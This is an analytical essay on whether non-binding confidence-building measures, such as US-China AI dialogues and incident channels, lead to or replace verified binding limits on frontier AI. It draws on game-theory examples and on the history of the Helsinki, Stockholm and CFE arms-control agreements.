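# Confidence-building measures and binding AI agreements: stepping stone or substitute?

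## What is the dispute about?

States that fear one another's weapons can reduce the danger by agreeing to limit the weapons, or by making it easier for each side to see what the other is doing. A limit requires a government to give something up and, if it is to inspire much trust, to let outsiders check. Talks, hotlines and data exchanges require far less, so they often come first, and sometimes no limit follows. Scholars and diplomats disagree about whether these less demanding steps make a limit more likely, or make it less likely by giving governments something easier to sign.

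The argument developed around nuclear and conventional arms and now extends to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. By late September 2026 the United States and China had held a dialogue on AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Both governments had also announced a planned incident channel, through which each would warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as being set up, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither country had accepted a limit on frontier AI that the other could check.

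### The terms

A confidence-building measure (CBM) makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting what the rival may build. The standard example is advance notice of a military exercise. Troops massing near a border for a drill look much like troops massing to invade, but a neighbour that received the dates and numbers weeks ahead can compare them with what it sees. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) traces the popularity of CBMs to the Cold War and explains why governments have returned to them when treaties are hard to conclude. A CBM requires little trust at the outset and has no legal force. A government can revoke it in protest at a competitor's behaviour, and the United States can adopt one without the approval of Congress.

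Their example for AI is an exchange of test results. One government would tell another what it had learned from red teaming a model, which means having people try to make it do harm, and from evaluations, which measure its abilities on set tasks. Such results show what a model can do with less risk of revealing how its makers built it. They might also help after an accident. If a government had already disclosed the flaw that caused it, other governments would more readily believe that the system had malfunctioned and that nobody had ordered an attack. Shoker and colleagues admit that the tests give only a partial view, since no team can question a very large model for long enough to find everything it can do. They also use the term CBM broadly, to include steps that restrict behaviour or capabilities. The narrower sense is better, because the broad one makes some CBMs limits already and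 so muddles the question of whether CBMs lead to limits.

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, so a state that violates it breaks the law even if the other parties cannot detect the violation. One example is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not cover national defence, and it does not limit how capable an AI system may be.

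Soft measures are commitments without legal force, including confidence-building measures, voluntary norms, declarations and dialogues. They can be substantive. At the end of the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each cut their tactical nuclear weapons by declaration rather than by treaty, in the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, offer those declarations as a model for dealing with China.

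A verified limit is a cap or ban that each party can check the others are obeying, using agreed methods. Frontier AI has none, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose two governments agreed that nobody on their territory would train a model using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), and that each let the other's inspectors count the chips in its large data centres. The cap applies to training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, which depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. A site with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, can perform at most 10¹⁹ per second, so it would need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days without a pause, to reach the cap. With 100,000 chips, it could reach the cap in under twelve days. Inspectors who knew the number of chips could therefore rule out a breach at that site for a given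 period without seeing the model, though they would still need some way of knowing that no second, undeclared site existed.

### Binding and verified are separate properties

An agreement's legal force is independent of its verification (the methods by which parties judge whether others comply). States have made both binding and non-binding agreements, with and without verification, though people often talk as if all agreements fell on a single scale from informal talks to inspected treaties.

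| | Agreed means of checking | No agreed means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| **Legally binding** | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987: a US-Soviet ban on a class of missiles, with on-site inspections | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972: a ban on developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, with no inspection system |
| **Not legally binding** | Stockholm Document, 1986: advance notice of large military exercises in Europe, with on-site inspections | Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026: human involvement in military decisions that use AI |

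The states that adopted the Stockholm Document called it politically binding, meaning a government that broke its word would lose credibility with the others but would not violate international law. They still gave one another the right to inspect. The inspectors checked military activity and the notices about it, not compliance with any ceiling on arsenals, so the document was a verified CBM rather than a verified limit. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, is legally binding and contains a broad ban, but it provides for no inspectors.

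The INF Treaty combined both properties, but it still ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of a breach. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical survey from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists the treaty among agreements that succeeded at least for a time.

The remaining cell contains a very recent case. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent said that both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Neither government has explained how anyone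 would monitor compliance, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said at the meeting that AI should always remain under human control, which is broader and vaguer than a rule about launching military operations. Without an agreed text, inspectors would not know which of the two commitments to check.

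The four cells are a simplification, because both properties come in degrees. CNAS points out that states have restrained themselves through treaties, customary law, non-binding instruments and even tacit understandings. Checking varies as much. Weapons that a state can develop in secret may require a formal inspection regime, while each side's own intelligence may be enough for others. States need sufficient transparency in either case, but transparency is risky, since a visit that reassures a rival may also reveal where one's forces are weak.

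Verification and legal force also deter cheating in different ways. A government tempted to cheat will consider how likely the others are to catch it and what would follow if they did. Verification makes detection more likely, while legal force mainly makes the consequences more serious. A treaty without inspections can therefore be legally binding and still easy to cheat on, and a soft measure that leads to such a treaty has not led to a verified limit. People who describe soft measures as stepping stones often overlook this and count any treaty as a success.

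### Three views of soft measures

On the stepping-stone view, a soft measure makes a later verified limit more likely or brings it about sooner. Kühn and Williams hold a version of this view. They declare classical nuclear arms control dead after the collapse of the US-Russian agreements, and they consider Washington much less able than it was to conclude and keep formal agreements because of partisanship in Congress. China refuses to begin with verifiable limits on its nuclear forces. They therefore propose informal initiatives that restrain risky military behaviour without counting weapons. They hope these initiatives will serve as a bridge until formal arrangements, possibly including limits on particular weapons, become viable again. Shoker and colleagues give a reason why AI in particular might need an early step. They argue that states will not join even a CBM unless they understand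 the risks in the same way, and that shared test results could give them common evidence. The same evidence, they add, might reduce fear of AI, in which case the demand for limits could shrink.

Those who see soft measures as a substitute expect them to make a verified limit less likely or to delay it. A declaration is easy to make and looks like action. Once leaders have one to show, public pressure for a limit can ease, and governments that never wanted a limit can answer demands for one by pointing to the process already under way. Kühn and Williams, though they favour informal measures, cite research by Westerwinter, Abbott and Biersteker which finds that informal institutions constrain powerful states less, which gives those states an incentive to prefer them. That finding does not show that informality blocks treaties. But a verified limit on frontier AI would need the consent of the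 strongest states, and on this account they also have the most reason to stop at soft measures.

The third position is that soft measures should not be judged by whether they lead to a treaty. A hotline that prevents one war caused by a misunderstanding is worthwhile even if no treaty ever follows. Shoker and colleagues give the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, during which the Russian military kept sharing information about its missile launches through an exchange that dates from the Cold War. Nobody expected the notices to lead to a new treaty. They were valuable because they reassured Washington when tension over possible nuclear use was high.

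This last view is compatible with either of the others. An incident channel could stop an AI accident from turning into a military crisis, but it could also weaken the case for limiting the rivalry by making it feel manageable. Someone who believed both would have to weigh a safer decade against a later limit, and would want to know how long the delay would be. The answer may also differ between measures. A ministerial dialogue that meets twice a year and a joint trial of inspection methods are both non-binding, but only the trial produces something that inspectors could later use.

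### What would have happened otherwise?

The stepping-stone claim and the substitute claim both compare a world with a soft measure to a world without it. Only one of those worlds exists, and the order of events in it proves little. On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals. On 5 August they and Britain signed a binding treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This sequence does not show that the hotline led to the treaty. The three governments had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both superpowers into wanting some control over their rivalry. The crisis could have produced both agreements, and the treaty might well have come without the hotline.

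Critics can make the same mistake. When a soft measure exists for years and no limit follows, they may say that the measure took the limit's place, even though states might never have agreed to a limit. CNAS concludes from the historical record that a weapon's military value is the most important factor in whether states want to control it. If so, governments will tend to settle for soft measures precisely when a weapon is too useful to give up. A list of such cases would show many soft measures and few limits even if no soft measure had prevented a limit.

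The argument that one agreement leads to another needs the same caution. CNAS suggests that the 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines probably enabled the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and that the strategic treaties of the Cold War probably had a snowballing effect. But public revulsion at weapons that go on killing civilians after a war could also explain both bans, and friendlier relations between the superpowers could explain the run of treaties. In addition, these are all cases of one binding agreement following another, so they leave open whether a non-binding measure can lead to a binding one.

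In an invented example, a US-China dialogue raises the chance of a verified limit on frontier AI within ten years from 10 to 15 per cent. The dialogue is then a stepping stone, even though the most likely outcome is still no limit. If it instead lowers the chance from 40 to 30 per cent, it is a substitute, even though a limit may still follow and the dialogue's organisers will then take credit for it. The claim that a soft measure is useful in itself also depends on a comparison, namely whether some crisis would have gone worse without the hotline, the notice or the visit.

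Nobody can observe what would have happened without a confidence-building measure, but some evidence bears on that question more directly than dates do. One useful comparison is between two similar negotiations, only one of which began with such a measure. If treaty drafters copied their inspection procedures from an earlier voluntary arrangement, that suggests the arrangement saved them work. Records of what officials said in private are stronger evidence. They might show that a minister refused to discuss a cap because a dialogue was already dealing with the matter, which would be evidence of substitution, or that a minister accepted inspectors because earlier visits had gone well, which would be evidence for the stepping stone.

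## How could soft measures lead to binding limits, or replace them?

Lawyers and political scientists treat this as a question about "soft law" and "hard law". Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), argue that governments choose softer forms when these solve the problem better, so a non-binding text is not always a failed treaty. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010), adopt Abbott and Snidal's definition, under which law is hard to the extent that it is binding and precise and gives a third party authority to interpret and implement it. An agreement can harden in one of these respects and stay soft in another. Members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, adopted a non-binding declaration on cultural diversity in 2001 and a binding convention in 2005, but the convention offers only voluntary conciliation for disputes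 between its parties.

Abbott and Snidal call soft law, in some cases, "a way station to harder legalization", and they list three pathways. A framework convention can acquire detailed obligations, an agreement among a few states can gain members, and a binding instrument can replace a non-binding one. The list does not explain why a government that has made an easy promise would go on to make a more demanding one, and some possible mechanisms would lead it to stop after the easy one.

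### Learning what a rival intends

Two governments may both prefer mutual restraint to a race and still race, because each fears that the other would exploit its restraint. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Andrew Kydd modelled a way out of it, in which small cooperative acts could make larger ones possible. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes tested his model in a laboratory.

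In Kydd's model, two players meet twice, and the first meeting can have lower stakes than the second. Each player knows its own type but not the other's. A benign player likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile one would rather exploit a partner who cooperates. Both lose equally if exploited, but only the hostile player gives up a gain by cooperating. A benign player is therefore always more willing to take the risk, so there must be some size of first step that it will take and a hostile player will not. A hostile player would copy a smaller step to lull its partner before the larger second round, and even a benign player would not risk a larger step. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst of one another, doubt that this middle range exists in practice. Kydd replies that it exists at every level of distrust, and that very distrustful rivals need only start with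 a smaller step.

The model implies that many confidence-building measures reveal little about a government's intentions. A government with hostile plans gives up almost nothing by attending a dialogue, so its rival learns little from its attendance. Hosting invited visitors at a sensitive site is more informative, because a government with something to hide would want to refuse.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play the game repeatedly for small sums of money. Benign players made less than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves when the opening stakes were lowest and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest, so cooperating at higher stakes was better evidence that a player was benign. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round after intermediate opening stakes, as Kydd predicted, but far less often than he predicted. Even when each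 player knew that the other had a two-thirds chance of being benign, the best rate was 54 per cent. When the chance was one-third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time at intermediate stakes. The percentages should not be carried over to diplomacy, because the players were students playing for a dollar and, unlike ministers, had no intelligence services. The pattern is still discouraging, since reassurance worked worst for the players who started with the least trust.

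### A worked example

A government must choose between restraining its AI programme and racing, and its payoff depends on what its rival does. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Government races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint then yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if 4*p* exceeds 2 + *p*, which requires *p* to be above 2/3. A government that puts *p* at 0.5 will race, although it would prefer mutual restraint.

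Suppose the rival now accepts a measure that 90 per cent of restrained governments and 30 per cent of racing ones would accept. If 100 possible rivals are split evenly between the two kinds, 45 restrained and 15 racing governments accept. The chance that a rival who accepted is restrained is then 45 out of 60, or 0.75, which is above the 2/3 the government needs to hold back. If 80 per cent of racing governments would accept the measure, the chance is only 45 out of 85, or 0.53, and the government still races. Six measures of this second kind would together raise the chance just past 2/3 if each were an independent test, but they would not be, because a government that came to the first meeting to hide its plans has the same reason to come to the next five.

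Suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would gain a lasting military advantage. Racing then yields 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Restraint could be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint would race, so no amount of reassurance would help.

Detection could make restraint the better choice. Suppose the rival restrains itself but goes back to racing if it detects cheating, so that cheating yields 5 if undetected and only 2 if detected. If *d* is the probability of detection, cheating yields an average of 2*d* + 5(1 − *d*), or 5 − 3*d*. This is less than the 4 from restraint once *d* is above 1/3, so inspectors can deter cheating without being infallible.

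Confidence-building and inspection can also work together in this example. A government that is 75 per cent sure its rival will restrain, and would still get 0 by restraining against a racer, needs a chance of detection above 5/9, or about 56 per cent, to prefer restraint. If it is only 50 per cent sure, even certain detection leaves it indifferent. (The payoff of 0 is somewhat harsh, since inspectors would also catch the rival and the government could respond before it lost everything.) So when the temptation is 5, a measure that raised the government's belief from 0.5 to 0.75 would not produce restraint by itself, but it would make a limit worth accepting if inspection met that detection threshold. This version of the stepping-stone argument depends on the measure being one that most racing governments would refuse.

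It also depends on the figure of 2 for detected cheating. The strategist Fred Iklé asked what happens after detection, and the National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines that question through four cases of violation, from Versailles to North Korea. If the injured side only protests, cheating is still worth close to 5 and the inspectors deter nobody.

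### Preparing the parts of a treaty

A voluntary trial can show what inspectors can detect before anyone's security depends on the answer. A trial count of the chips in one data centre, for instance, would show how often the count was wrong, how long it took and which commercial or military secrets leaked. If the method worked, lawyers could write it into a treaty. The Stockholm inspections gave European armies this kind of practice before any treaty capped their conventional forces. If the method failed, negotiators could look for a limit that was easier to check, though opponents of any limit would also cite the failure. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes monitoring, which is gathering data, from verification proper, which is a political judgement about whether a party has complied. A trial lets governments practise monitoring, but it cannot prepare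 them to accuse a rival whose cooperation they need on something else.

Every standing measure also needs people to run it, and they may come to want a larger agreement, which would give them more to do. Staff on an incident line or in a small secretariat learn whom to call and which promises the other side can keep. Shaffer and Pollack cite John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos, who found that countries copied one another's rules in all thirteen areas of business regulation they studied, often with the help of networks of like-minded experts. The finding may not transfer, because business regulators probably agree with their foreign counterparts more than defence officials agree with theirs. People who want the process to continue also don't always want a binding limit. A secretariat whose budget depends on every member's goodwill has a reason to keep the most divisive proposal off the agenda.

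A cap requires shared definitions. Negotiators setting a limit on training compute, for instance, must decide whether to count the calculations used to adjust a finished model, or to generate artificial data for training the next one. Officials can settle such points in a voluntary reporting scheme, where a poor answer does little damage and they can correct it the following year. The scheme also provides baseline data, a record of where each side stood before any limit applied. According to Shaffer and Pollack, David Trubek and his co-authors expect voluntary standards to become binding rules in this way, as peer review and comparison of practice reduce uncertainty and bring the participants closer to agreement.

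Supporters of voluntary reporting tend to overlook that governments have a reason to distort their data once they suspect it will be used to set a cap. If a treaty is likely to require a cut of 20 per cent from declared levels, a government that declares 120 when the truth is 100 will keep 96 instead of 80. Shaffer and Pollack observe the same problem in the Codex Alimentarius, the international body for food standards. The European Union pressed for voluntary Codex texts on precaution because it hoped to influence how the World Trade Organization (WTO) applied binding trade law. When participants expect a soft text to have binding consequences, they bargain over it as they would over a treaty, and lose some of the open exchange of information that made it attractive. A reporting scheme may therefore produce more honest data if nobody advertises it as the first stage of a cap.

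Finally, a norm can become law if treaty drafters adopt it, or if states follow it so consistently, and with such a sense of obligation, that it becomes customary law, which binds without any signature. Ku and Diehl (2009), in *International Law*, cite the rules on the continental shelf, which began as custom and later entered a convention. They also mention the voluntary code on pesticides that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted in 1985. In 1998, the Rotterdam Convention legally required an importing country's consent before certain dangerous chemicals could be shipped there, a practice that governments had first tried voluntarily.

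Other norms stall. In its best-known form, the precautionary principle bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone action against serious environmental harm. It appeared in a UN charter in 1982 and in the Rio Declaration in 1992, but the United States fought its recognition in trade disputes, and WTO panels declined to rule on whether it had become customary law. A norm on frontier AI would face similar trouble if either the United States or China opposed it. Even if the norm became binding, governments would still have to negotiate inspections.

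### Does good compliance show that states are ready for more?

Supporters of gradual progress can point out that states mostly keep their agreements, even those with no penalty for violations. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) uses the term "managerial school" for a group of scholars in which Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes are prominent. These scholars trace most violations to unclear texts, weak administration and changed circumstances, and would respond with consultation, technical help and greater openness. If they are right, a modest agreement could grow into a demanding one without much need for threats.

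Downs and colleagues accept the record of compliance but reject the conclusion drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts. Her own district has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, yet its orchestra makes no more mistakes than the other, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestra may now be playing easier music. Governments likewise choose which agreements to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to be broken. Downs and colleagues therefore judge an agreement by its depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A country that planned to build 80 missiles can comply fully with a cap of 100 without changing its plans.

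They illustrate the point with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so a stronger threat is needed to sustain the agreement. A 5 per cent cut requires the threat of two periods of retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much the players value the future, and cannot be applied to computer chips. But the need for stronger punishment as agreements deepen is more general. If a government has faithfully reported its military exercises for ten years, it has shown that it will do something that requires little sacrifice, which is weak evidence that it would obey a cap on its most valuable technology.

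In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, Raustiala (2000) distinguishes compliance, which means only that conduct matches a rule, from effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the conduct. This distinction can support the case for soft measures. Governments may promise more when nobody can enforce the text, so a voluntary commitment they keep only in part could change their behaviour more than a cautious treaty they keep in full.

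The Chayeses also argue that cheating is less profitable when it is likely to be discovered, even if no sanction follows. This is partly true in an arms race, because the rival can punish cheating by resuming its own programme, without needing a court. Moreover, as Downs and colleagues concede, an agreement's depth is hard to measure because it requires guessing what states would have done otherwise.

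Their critique holds against the argument that compliance with an easy measure proves readiness for a hard one. It is weaker against the other routes. For example, a joint inspection exercise may require almost nothing of the two governments and still give them a method that works.

### How a soft measure could take a limit's place

Public pressure for a limit is likely to be strongest just after an accident, so a government that announces a dialogue then may only need to wait for news coverage to fade. A partial binding agreement can also relieve the pressure, as the 1963 test ban may have done when it ended fallout from the signatories' tests but let the tests continue underground. The public pays little attention to international negotiations in any case. Braithwaite and Drahos recount that as many as 500,000 people joined rallies in India in 1993 against new international rules on patents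 and copyright, though no consumer movement had taken a serious part in the years of negotiation before that. But a soft measure can revive attention. Annual meetings give journalists an occasion to ask what has changed, and critics can judge a government against a promise it has published. Whether a soft measure does more to relieve pressure or to revive attention probably depends on whether it produces anything that outsiders can read.

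Weak terms can also become hard to replace. Once officials have adopted a definition and companies have built their reporting systems around it, a stricter one imposes new costs on all of them. States that like the existing terms can call any change a breach of the consensus. Shaffer and Pollack describe this effect in existing hard law, where everyone comes to expect the agreed rules and rival proposals struggle to win support. They also note that binding agreements are harder to adapt than soft ones. The risk of getting stuck with weak terms therefore justifies caution about voluntary texts, and even more caution about a weak treaty signed in haste.

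A third danger is that taking part makes a government look responsible while it continues to race. In the worked example, 80 per cent of racing governments would accept the measure, so accepting it brings them good publicity even though it is weak evidence of restraint. The legal scholar Jan Klabbers has objected to soft law on similar grounds, calling it a smokescreen behind which administrators exercise power at citizens' expense. The danger is greatest where outsiders cannot tell the measure from a limit. A government that claims credit for restraint can be accused of hypocrisy if its conduct becomes known, so a declaration is less useful as cover when it comes with published data.

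A forum can also be created to delay a limit, or come to be used for that purpose. A state that opposes a limit has a reason to join the talks, insist that they are the only proper place for the subject, and then withhold its consent. Where decisions need consensus, one such state can block agreement. Shaffer and Pollack show how governments move an issue between institutions to find the one that favours them, and sometimes create inconsistent rules on purpose. Supporters of a limit can respond by leaving and concluding an agreement among themselves, which is Abbott and Snidal's second pathway. That option is limited for frontier AI, because an agreement without the United States or China would leave out one of the two governments whose rivalry it was meant to contain.

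Some critics are more confident about these routes than the direct evidence warrants. Shaffer and Pollack mostly document states using soft law to weaken existing hard law. Shaffer and Pollack (2011), in *Hard versus Soft Law in International Security*, find the same in disputes over the legality of nuclear weapons and humanitarian armed intervention, where states and activists used non-binding pronouncements against long-standing binding rules. Using soft law to prevent a new treaty is different, and harder to demonstrate.

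Their work suggests that powerful states tend to use soft and hard law together, one building on the other, when they agree on an approach. When they disagree about who should bear the burdens, they are more likely to use one against the other. Game-theory models in which states can only cooperate or cheat leave out this kind of disagreement. Two governments might both want a cap on training compute and still disagree about its level, because a cap on future models would preserve the lead of whichever country had already trained the strongest ones. Dialogue can clarify that disagreement without reducing it.

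### What each route would leave behind

Each of these mechanisms should leave different evidence in a historical case about who used the earlier measure, what they reused from it, and whether it weakened demand for a treaty.

| Route | What to look for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning intentions | Private assessments of the rival improve after the measure, and officials cite it when they accept a limit | Assessments had already improved, for example after a change of leader |
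| Testing verification | Treaty drafters copy procedures, equipment or training from the trial | Drafters start afresh |
| Officials with a stake | The people who ran the measure propose or negotiate the limit | Leaders bypass them |
| Definitions and data | The treaty repeats earlier categories, and negotiators calculate its caps from exchanged data | Parties reopen the definitions or reject the data |
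| Norms becoming law | Negotiators or judges cite the norm as a reason for the binding rule | Powerful states keep denying that it binds them |
| Relief of public pressure | Campaigners or legislators who had demanded a limit drop the demand and point to the measure | The demand had faded earlier, or continues |
| Lock-in | Governments reject stronger terms because the existing text has settled the matter | Parties tighten the text without much dispute |
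| Legitimacy for racing | Officials cite the measure when they defend a new weapon or programme | Critics use the measure to stop or slow the programme |
| Capture of the forum | Opponents of a limit insist on the forum and then block proposals there | Supporters take the issue elsewhere and conclude a treaty |

Reuse is the easiest of these routes to establish, because a historian can compare the earlier document with the treaty. It is much harder to show that a soft measure reduced demand for binding limits. Campaigns also lose money and leaders, and voters turn to other worries, so a decline that follows a declaration needs some evidence that the declaration caused it, such as a legislator withdrawing a bill and giving the new talks as the reason. Historians of the Cold War can read some of what officials told one another in private, but most such papers on frontier AI remain closed. Missing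 evidence therefore counts less against a route in the recent cases than in the older ones.

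## Did the Helsinki process lead to the CFE Treaty?

In 1975 thirty-five states, including every member of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, voluntarily agreed to tell one another about large military exercises in Europe. A set of inspected but still non-binding measures followed. In 1990 the members of the two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which capped their tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe and let inspectors check. Few cases fit the stepping-stone view so closely, since largely the same governments took all three steps. But Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow in 1985, before the last two steps, and wanted cuts for reasons of his own, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier measures contributed to the treaty.

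### From Helsinki to Stockholm

The first measures appeared in the Helsinki Final Act, which closed the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). They were a small part of a text mostly about borders, human rights and economic ties. According to Darilek's *East–West Confidence-Building*, neutral and non-aligned countries pressed for them because they resented their exclusion from the alliances' separate talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions. Neither superpower was keen. Lachowski (2004), in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, adds that Moscow would have preferred reductions to come before confidence-building.

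Under the Final Act, governments were expected to give 21 days' notice of any exercise involving 25,000 troops or more. The host could decide whether to invite observers, nobody had a right to inspect, and on Soviet territory the measure applied only within 250 kilometres of the European border. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, reports in an article for the OSCE, the CSCE's successor, that governments gave notice of 72 large exercises between 1975 and 1986, and that observers attended 47 of them under narrow restrictions.

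Poland got little protection from these rules. In the spring of 1981, while the Solidarity trade union was challenging the country's communist government, four Warsaw Pact armies exercised there without notice, claiming that fewer than 25,000 troops were taking part. That autumn the Soviet Union announced an exercise near Poland, but it left out the number of troops, apparently about 100,000, and described an area roughly as large as Poland. Lachowski judges that confidence-building in its Helsinki form was "ineffective at best".

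In 1978, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had proposed something stronger, a two-phase conference covering Europe from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. The first phase would deal with confidence-building measures and the second with reducing conventional forces. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War* reconstructs the diplomacy from British, French and American archives. France's partners in the European Community endorsed the first phase and left the second for later. After three years of bargaining in Madrid, the CSCE states agreed in September 1983 on a mandate for the first phase. It required the new measures to be militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and to apply to the Soviet Union as far as the Urals.

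The conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984, at one of the worst moments of the Cold War. Soviet delegates had just walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in protest at new American deployments, and the talks on strategic weapons and on force reductions had also stopped. Stockholm was the only East-West arms forum still meeting. The American and Soviet foreign ministers attended the opening and agreed there that the force-reduction talks should resume, so in this case a conference on confidence-building measures helped revive a negotiation on arms limits.

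Inspection was the hardest issue. In June 1986 British and West German officials drafted a compromise that dropped inspection and strengthened the rules for observers. But on 26 June Gorbachev called Oleg Grinevsky, the head of the Soviet delegation, into a meeting of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. There Gorbachev supported inspection over the objections of Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff. Akhromeyev himself went to Stockholm in August to announce the concession. The resulting document went well beyond the Helsinki terms.

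| | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| **Exercises that require notice** | 25,000 troops or more | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| **Length of notice** | 21 days | 42 days |
| **Observers** | At the host's discretion | Compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops |
| **Inspections** | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal |
| **Soviet territory covered** | A strip 250 km deep | Everything west of the Urals |

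A government that received a request for inspection had to answer within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36. The inspectors could then spend 48 hours checking the area from the ground or the air, though the host could keep them out of sensitive sites. States also agreed not to hold exercises of more than 75,000 troops without announcing them more than a year ahead.

### From Stockholm to Paris

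In February 1987 the 16 members of NATO and the seven of the Warsaw Pact began to discuss a new negotiation on conventional forces, and they took almost two years to agree on its terms. The mandates of January 1989 set up two parallel negotiations in Vienna. All 35 states in the Helsinki process would work on further confidence-building measures in one, and the 23 alliance members would negotiate reductions in the other. According to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists, the second mandate called for removing the ability to launch a surprise attack, through larger cuts by the stronger side, equal levels at the end and intrusive verification. The 23 alliance members began negotiating in March 1989 and signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990.

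The treaty set equal ceilings on tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and combat helicopters for two "groups of states parties". French negotiators had insisted on that phrase so that the text would not name the alliances. Each group then divided its ceilings among its members. According to *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Wilcox, 2020), no state could hold more than about a third of the permitted total, a rule aimed mainly at Soviet forces stationed in Eastern Europe. The treaty also set local ceilings, such as 2,250 tanks, 2,500 armoured combat vehicles and 1,500 artillery pieces for the Soviet army in its Kiev Military District.

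Negotiators put some issues they could not settle in the treaty into softer, politically binding texts. One declaration capped land-based naval aircraft at 400 for any one state and 430 for each alliance. A 1992 agreement limited troop numbers, with Germany accepting a maximum of 345,000. These soft commitments supplemented the treaty's legally binding limits, a role that neither the stepping-stone view nor the substitute view suggests.

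### What the treaty reused

Kosaka argues that the Stockholm agreement opened the way to the CFE negotiations and established inspection for later treaties. Lachowski and Rotfeld (2002) argue more broadly in *Success or Failure?* that confidence-building measures survived years of enmity and "paved the way" to more substantial steps, while the talks that aimed directly at limits failed. The order of events alone would not establish either claim, but the treaty also took over parts of the earlier arrangements, which is better evidence.

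The zone it covers is the CFE Treaty's clearest inheritance from the Helsinki process. The line at the Urals went from the French proposal into the Madrid mandate, the Stockholm Document and finally the CFE Treaty. Leonid Brezhnev had accepted it for confidence-building measures in February 1981, when the force-reduction talks were making no progress. A state can more easily agree to report exercises across a large area than to destroy tanks in it, so negotiating confidence-building measures first probably settled a boundary that would have been harder to agree on later. Soviet officials had a separate reason to like the wider zone. In a 1987 paper, the Defence Ministry complained that the older talks covered only Central Europe, where the Warsaw Pact had more troops than NATO and therefore looked worst.

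The evidence on inspection is more mixed. The Federation of American Scientists account describes the Stockholm Document as the first multinational agreement in which the Soviet Union allowed inspections on its territory to verify arms control. The first mutual observations followed in 1987, and the OSCE article reports that they confirmed compliance and brought officers from the two sides into professional contact. But officers who watch an exercise learn little about how to count all the tanks in a country, and the INF Treaty's inspections, agreed in December 1987, also gave both sides practice. Stockholm probably contributed most by establishing that foreigners could inspect Soviet territory at all, an argument the Soviet General Staff had already lost by the time the CFE talks opened.

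Some of the same people also took part in both processes. Grinevsky, who had won that argument, went on to lead the Soviet delegation at the CFE talks, and CSCE delegates took part in the first informal meetings of the 23 states in 1987. But delegates from the force-reduction talks took part in those meetings too, so the negotiators' experience did not come only from confidence-building.

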